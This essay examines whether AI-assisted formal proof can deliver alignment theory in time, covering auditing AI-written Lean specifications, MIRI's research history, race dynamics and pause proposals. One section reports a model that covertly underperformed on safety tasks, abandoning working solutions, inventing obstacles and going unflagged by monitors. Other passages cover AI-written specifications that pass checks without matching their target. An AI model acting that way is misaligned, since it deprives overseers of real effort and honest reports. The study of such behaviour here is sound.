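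RESI's founders take encryption as their model. Early encryption schemes were repeatedly attacked and repaired. Then researchers found exact definitions of security and invented schemes that met them under stated assumptions, and some of those schemes have withstood decades of attack. The founders plan to use AI throughout their research, including to suggest ideas, attack proposed definitions, and write and check proofs. When asked whether this approach is fast enough, they answer that it has to be, and that partial results can already improve current systems.

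AI could speed up some of the research described so far, such as testing designs for a corrigible agent against the five conditions of Soares and colleagues. An AI that is good at mathematics could test many designs in a day and find a proof or a counterexample for some of them. It could also look for ways to remove the assumptions in Demski and colleagues' tiling theorems, or for hidden restrictions like the one that limits Nayebi's many-round theorem to agents that barely value the future.

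AI theorem provers can't find proofs that don't exist, and Löb's theorem limits them just as it limits human mathematicians. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't guarantee that a useful property of a large neural network has a proof short enough for anyone to find.

### Missing definitions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, objects that alignment theory lacks concepts and definitions rather than proofs. Tsimerman seems to agree about what is missing. He told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence". He sees this as a reason to involve mathematicians, who are used to working on problems without knowing the answer.

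The recent successes of AI are mostly consistent with the objection. Fermat wrote down his theorem around 1637 and Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, so anyone who wanted to prove them knew exactly what to prove. Nobody has a comparable statement of full alignment to give to an AI. The AI could suggest definitions, but someone would have to judge whether they were good.

Mathematicians often need a new concept to prove an old conjecture, so inventing concepts and proving theorems aren't sharply separate. An AI that proves enough hard conjectures will probably have to invent some concepts too. Mathematicians can tell that a new concept worked when it leads to a proof of something they already wanted to know. But a new definition of deception might lead to beautiful theorems and still classify some deceptive AIs as honest.

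RESI's founders partly answer this by arguing that definitions and constructions develop together. If every attempt to meet a definition fails, an impossibility proof can reveal that people were asking for the wrong thing. Faster proofs would therefore help them discard bad definitions sooner. But cryptographers also improved their definitions by learning from successful attacks, and people may not be able to learn from a superintelligence's successful attacks.

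### Auditing what the AI wrote

If AI writes the definitions as well as the proofs, people have to audit the definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but isn't. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody can prove it, and the failed attempts would reveal the mistake.

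Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which researchers asked AI systems to translate mathematics into Lean. They deliberately supplied the false step that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system translated the step but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a theorem that Lean would accept.

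The same thing could happen in a proof about an AI. Someone might prove that the AI never deceives its supervisors, provided that they always have all the information it has. The proof could be flawless, but no real supervisor meets that condition.

Current models often write formal statements that pass automated checks but don't match what they are supposed to describe. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, cite an agent that wrote Lean versions of graduate-level statements. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially returned the specification from the research paper that had introduced the underlying algorithm. This specification passed every check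 but had little to do with etcd's code.

Asking another AI to do the audit helps somewhat, but in a study of software specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A second AI judge might catch some of those, unless it tends to miss the same kinds of faults.

Even when an AI has proved a famous theorem, people may not have checked what the formal version states. The Xena post discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom had its AI prove a formal version. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

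A successful proof is good evidence that the definitions are right in this case, because the classification is a complete list of groups. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. A definition of alignment doesn't have this protection. If an AI makes the definition too loose, more programs satisfy it and the proof gets easier, so a successful proof could be a sign that the definition is wrong.

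People also misread what others have proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, almost half of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw it might easily assume so.

Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. People used to trust projects like seL4 partly because experts wouldn't spend years proving something trivial. Other experts then reviewed the result and built on it, and they still found bugs. Now that an AI can produce a proof in days, a proof is no longer much evidence that anyone thought carefully about the theorem.

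An AI can help with the audit without anyone having to trust it. People could ask it for a proved example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions, which would have exposed the step with 3*ˣ* = 5. They could also require proofs that the definition of alignment rejects systems known to be bad, such as AIXI when it seizes its reward wire, or the AI that covers the world with pictures of smiles. They could then ask several AIs to find a harmful system that the definition accepts. People can check a counterexample directly, as Keles observes they can with a bug report. If the AIs find none, either the definition is good or they didn't look hard enough.

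### AI that doesn't do its best

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes didn't try hard enough. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities research. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capabilities framing. It didn't tell anyone it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

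The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of them. A request to prove a theorem about corrigibility might raise fewer doubts, or it might raise more, since the theorem would make it easier for people to switch an AI off. The tasks involved coding, not mathematics, so the result is only indirect evidence about theorem proving. The problem appeared in the more capable model, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

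Proof checkers were designed to catch provers' mistakes, and they work almost as well against provers that cheat, but they can't make a prover try. If an AI returns without a proof, the theorem may be false or too hard, or the AI may have stopped early. People could ask it to prove that any obstacle it reports is real, but most failed attempts at a hard problem produce neither a proof nor a refutation.

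| Fault | Does a proof checker catch it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Yes, unless the checker has a bug | A second, independent checker |
| The AI adds an axiom or leaves a gap | Yes, if people specify which axioms it may use and forbid gaps | – |
| The AI proves an easier theorem than people asked for | Only if people fixed the exact statement first | Comparing the two statements |
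| Nothing satisfies the assumptions | No | A proved example that satisfies them |
| The mathematical model doesn't match the real system | No | Running both on the same inputs |
| The definition isn't what people want | No | A search for bad cases that it accepts |
| The AI holds back its best work | No | Matched tasks, or other AIs |

In Anthropic and Theorem's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the interpreter against real Python, the researchers ran both on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, which leaves about 850 programs on which they differed. It describes these differences as known edge cases.

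Researchers can use matched tasks to detect an AI that is holding back, but they need many of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, they need about 500 independent items under each framing. They could assemble that many small theorems with known proofs, but not 500 comparable problems like "find the right definition of deception". They therefore have no similar way to tell whether an AI is doing its best on the part of the theory where people most need help.

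## Whether the theory can be finished in time

AI may make proofs much cheaper, but companies also use it to build the next AI sooner. A developer who follows the proof-checked strategy has to finish the theory before building an AGI, and competitors don't. Let *T* be the time it takes to finish the theory, *B* the time it then takes to build an AGI that satisfies it, and *A* the time until somebody else builds an AGI without it. The strategy succeeds only if

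$$T + B < A$$

Suppose the theory takes 15 years, building the AGI takes another 10, and a competitor needs 20 years to build its own. The theory would be ready five years before the competitor's AGI, but the proved AGI would arrive five years after it. The careful developer could try to work faster than its competitors, persuade them to use the theory, or persuade them to slow down. MIRI has hoped for each of these at different times.

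### The race objection

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) that a team willing to use any method that worked would build AGI before one that waited for a perfect theory. They granted that the Singularity Institute led in the theory of friendliness, since almost nobody else worked on it, but saw no reason to expect it to lead in building AGI, where the projects of the time were big, messy systems. They added that even with a finished theory, the institute would need shortcuts to turn it into a working program, and the proof might then no longer describe what the program did.

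Some of the institute's staff had told them the opposite. They thought that nobody can add safety to a finished AGI, so research on friendliness has to produce better principles for designing the whole system, and that those principles would give the institute a decisive lead. When Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, was asked why anyone should expect its design to be ahead, he answered, "We shouldn't. It probably won't." He thought the institute could still try, and could also try to influence the people who would build AGI 10 to 40 years later, though he expected that most of them weren't yet working on it.

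Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to develop imperfect safeguards alongside the theory and promote them to other researchers. They compared a plan with a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety to one with a 40 percent chance of producing a safeguard that works 40 percent of the time. The second plan has a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of keeping people safe.

Yudkowsky replied that safeguards that sound as if they have a 40 percent chance of working really have almost none, because each self-modification adds another chance of ruining the AI's goals. In Fox and Sotala's example, the theory is the better bet if the safeguard works less than 25 percent of the time. Both sides agreed that imperfect safeguards would be useless if the first AGI quickly made itself superintelligent. If progress were slower, safeguards might hold long enough for others to finish the theory. One commenter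 doubted that this would help, since nobody can ask an AGI to solve a problem they can't state.

AI progress has so far been closer to the slower path. People have used very capable AIs for years, with imperfect safeguards, and none has taken over. That favors Fox and Sotala's advice to work on the systems others are building, although nobody has used the extra time to finish the theory.

Anthropic has tried something like their advice while competing in the race itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices put pressure on the others. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually become much more interested in it. He says leading the field gives Anthropic more influence, but concedes that it also speeds up the race.

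### MIRI's attempt

According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner. By 2003 he had realized that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It also spent years building a community of people interested in the subject.

MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would stop running conferences and rationality training and do only research. In a discussion that Open Philanthropy later published, Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI would have to. He said the AGI didn't have to come from "MIRI's basement", but its builders would need to have taken safety seriously from the start. He had little hope that MIRI could approach a project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, and make its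 AI safe with research results.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt saw more of a trade-off, in which people could apply safety research later in a project if they had done more of it. Building safety in from the beginning would take less research, but persuading the builders would take much more effort. Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety.

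MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued the move towards research, leaving most outreach to university groups and others. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* announced an agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, covering problems such as how an AI can reason about itself.

By 2017 MIRI's leaders had become more worried that AGI would arrive soon. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* described a plan to explore new research directions alongside the old ones. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 update* that MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, with a way of building AI that people could understand and align from the start. MIRI didn't expect its methods to compete with neural networks on speed or efficiency. It decided to keep most new results private.

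Soares described the purpose of the research as deconfusion, which means learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when someone subtracts infinity from both sides? This confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but later mathematicians worked out clearer concepts that any student can now learn. Soares hoped to do the same for words like "optimization" and "alignment", then pass that understanding to whoever was building AGI.

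MIRI no longer had to build anything first, but it still had to finish the theory in time, and Soares saw that its competitors had an advantage. Aiming an AGI at a chosen goal requires clear concepts, but people can reach AGI by trial and error without them, since evolution produced human intelligence without any concepts.

In 2018 he was hopeful, writing that nobody on the team expected the new research to die soon and that MIRI might well resolve enough of the confusion before anyone built AGI. He also reported stumbling across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which he planned to publish eventually. But MIRI was already aiming at less than full alignment. It hoped to meet the basic requirements for an AGI that performs limited tasks, not one that pursues everything humanity would want.

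In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They thought they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and preferred to look for something with a real chance of influencing the first AGI systems. Some of the researchers left, but work on the older agenda continued on a small scale.

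In late 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation incredibly grim and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2022, he and Soares still considered their past research a failure and knew of no new direction promising enough for MIRI to focus on.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 then led MIRI to change its strategy. The models were better than some of its staff had expected, which made a technical solution in time seem even less likely. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. By early 2024 its priorities were policy, communication and research, in that order. One senior colleague disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should use it to support regulation.

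### Why the work fell short

Soares gave three possible reasons for the failure of the 2017 project: MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was inherently hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He didn't know which was true. Outsiders are less able to judge because MIRI never published most of the work.

The published research gives some reason to think the problem is very hard. Soares and his colleagues couldn't meet all five of their conditions for a shutdown button, even though it looked like a small, well-defined part of alignment. The tiling theorems needed assumptions that no realistic agent meets. Researchers outside MIRI have since improved on some of these results without removing the main difficulties.

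But very few people tried. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counts 227 serious applications to attend its workshops in the second half of that year. MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising by the time of the review, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* puts its spending at $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Over those five years, it spent between $29 million and $36 million on all its work. ARIA's £59 million program had the more modest goal of proving AI's actions safe.

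More money might not have helped much at first. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had previously known only one way to speed up its research, which was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI's secrecy then made it harder for anyone else to contribute or find mistakes. Because MIRI was small and worked mostly in private, its failure is weak evidence that a large, open field would also fail.

Neural networks left less time to finish the theory and made it harder to apply. MIRI had studied agents whose reasoning people could read and prove things about, and then tried to invent an alternative to gradient descent. Meanwhile, other developers built increasingly capable AIs that nobody understood. Muehlhauser had foreseen this kind of AI in 2013, but MIRI had no way to ensure that an understandable alternative would be built first.

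Some alignment researchers thought MIRI should have switched sooner to working directly on neural networks. In a heated online discussion in 2021, one of them complained that MIRI had kept to its own framework through every big improvement in deep learning. The critic later apologized for the tone but still thought the issues mattered. Others replied that Yudkowsky thought aligning neural networks was possible, but that people were very unlikely to manage it before AGI.

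According to one participant's summary, Yudkowsky thinks a safe approach is useless if it takes over two years longer than an unsafe one. By that standard, almost any plan to finish a theory first is useless unless competitors wait.

MIRI's record therefore supports the race objection much more than the claim that the theory is impossible. Fox and Sotala correctly predicted that teams using messy methods would get ahead of the theory. Abandoning the 2017 project after three years would have made little sense if AGI had been a century away.

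### No demand for proof, but a call to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer ask for a proof that a superintelligence will be good, and they doubt that such a proof is possible even in principle. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that even if people could get one, it probably wouldn't be worth what it would take. They approve of society taking justified risks.

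By July 2026, MIRI was calling a halt to all AI development "the only reasonable response" until someone solves alignment. This sounds like the proof-checked strategy without the requirement of a formal proof, and it may seem inconsistent to ask for so much caution while rejecting the strictest standard of evidence.

The two positions are compatible because one concerns how much risk people should accept and the other concerns how much they face now. Someone might accept a 1 percent chance of extinction in return for the benefits of superintelligence, but think that the chance today is 90 percent. That person would want development to stop now and resume when the chance falls to 1 percent, without requiring a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one with a faulty seat belt.

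In the terms Rohin Shah used in 2019, they reject the normative claim that nobody should build powerful AI without a proof-level guarantee. They accept something close to the empirical claim that catastrophe is nearly inevitable, but only for AI built with anything like today's understanding. Their conclusion therefore depends on the 90 percent risk in the example. Someone who put the present risk at 2 percent and shared their willingness to take justified risks might reasonably continue building AI.

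They have kept the proof-checked strategy's order of work, solving alignment before building superintelligence. A proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but without a proof it is less clear when alignment has been solved. Someone has to judge that people understand it well enough, and governments or companies that wanted to resume would have a reason to make that judgment early.

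*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a halt to dangerous AI advances. The halt would keep today's safe uses of AI and last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues don't know how hard alignment is, so they want governments to prepare for a long halt. They also expect other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, to take at least years to deal with.

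In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic argued that it lacked a good plan for ending the halt. The critic would let development continue whenever people had a credible argument that a system was safe, even if that argument relied on controlling the system rather than on its being aligned. A defender thought it better to leave the decision to people in the future, who would know more. Leaving the decision open acknowledges the uncertainty, but countries would have to sign an agreement without knowing what would release them from it.

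Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt to align superintelligence at their present level of ability. They have also suggested using the halt to make people smarter first, for example by running human minds as software. One commenter objected that this technology seems many decades away. If so, the halt would also have to last for decades.

### How much time a slowdown would buy

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if there were two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. A slowdown can help only with the lack of time.

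Nobody knows how much time is left to finish the theory before AGI is built. In a 2016 comment on the blog Econlib, Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't name a year for AGI and that nobody else knew it well either. He recalled that Enrico Fermi had said useful nuclear power was 50 years away, two years before Fermi oversaw the building of the first reactor.

The expected wait for AGI has become much shorter. In 2013 Muehlhauser talked about people building AGI in 10 to 40 years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was nine years, though one person said 52. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI may be able "in the near future" to build its own successor, which would build the next one, without human involvement or understanding. He thought it would be dangerous for any company to let this happen.

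Amodei's proposed remedy is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. The company couldn't use the model to improve future models during the wait, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

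A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 50 percent faster than the last. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Over six such waits, they lose 120 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with a much more detailed model made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model too, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation. The two analyses measure the delay to slightly different points:

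| Measure | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The point where AI fully automates AI research is delayed less, by about two months. In the model, Anthropic's six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

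In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the wait he proposed would provide far less time than that, only four months. MIRI decided to concentrate on research in 2013 and admitted failure in 2020, a period about 20 times as long. AI might let researchers work much faster than MIRI did, but they would have to work about 20 times as fast just to match those seven years, which didn't produce the theory.

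Amodei proposed the wait to allow time to assess new models and make them safer with existing methods, not to complete a theory of alignment. A few months may be useful for that work, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it is nowhere near enough. He compares the proposal to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

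OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal has no fixed duration. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and Altman says the limits can rise as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

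In principle, this proposal could allow more time than any fixed wait, because AI would stay at its current limit indefinitely if nobody could demonstrate adequate safeguards for the next step. If the required safeguard were a proof of full alignment, the proposal would amount to the proof-checked strategy. But Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and a company could meet a weaker requirement in weeks. Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

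Only a halt like MIRI's is meant to last until the theory is finished. Lifland also thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, and doubts that companies will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI doing some of the research. An agreement could fail long before the theory is finished. The halt described in MIRI's announcement of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers all work that advances the frontier of general AI, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Governments would therefore have to keep enforcing it against companies and countries that believed the next step was safe.

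### The cost of waiting

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that people can build AI safely, that it has great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he doesn't consider delay neutral.

MIRI agrees that the benefits could be enormous. Soares wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping people out. The disagreement is about how much each year of waiting reduces the risk. Suppose AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. Counting only the lives of the about 8 billion people alive now, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, since 0.25 percent of 8 billion is 20 million. A ten-year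 delay would have to lower it by more than 2.5 points.

Someone who thinks extinction is the likely result of going ahead will consider that a small loss, provided that researchers use the time well. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small without a pause. If he is right, a long halt would achieve much less. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose interests would favor waiting if the delay made their existence more likely. And some medical benefits would continue during a halt if researchers could still use today's models.

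A halt could also slow some safety research. The critic who wanted a clearer way to end MIRI's halt considered this a major drawback, because people who work on the safety of neural networks learn by studying new ones. This matters less to someone who expects the solution to come from theory. But MIRI no longer has a theory it has much hope in, and a halt that prevented experiments might limit what researchers could do with the extra time.

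Competition with China is the hardest practical problem. If American companies stopped alone, Chinese companies could keep going and eventually overtake them. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too small to allow the many years that safety requires, so a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement. Lifland would have American companies pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. In that case, the time available for theory would depend mainly on the size of the American lead.
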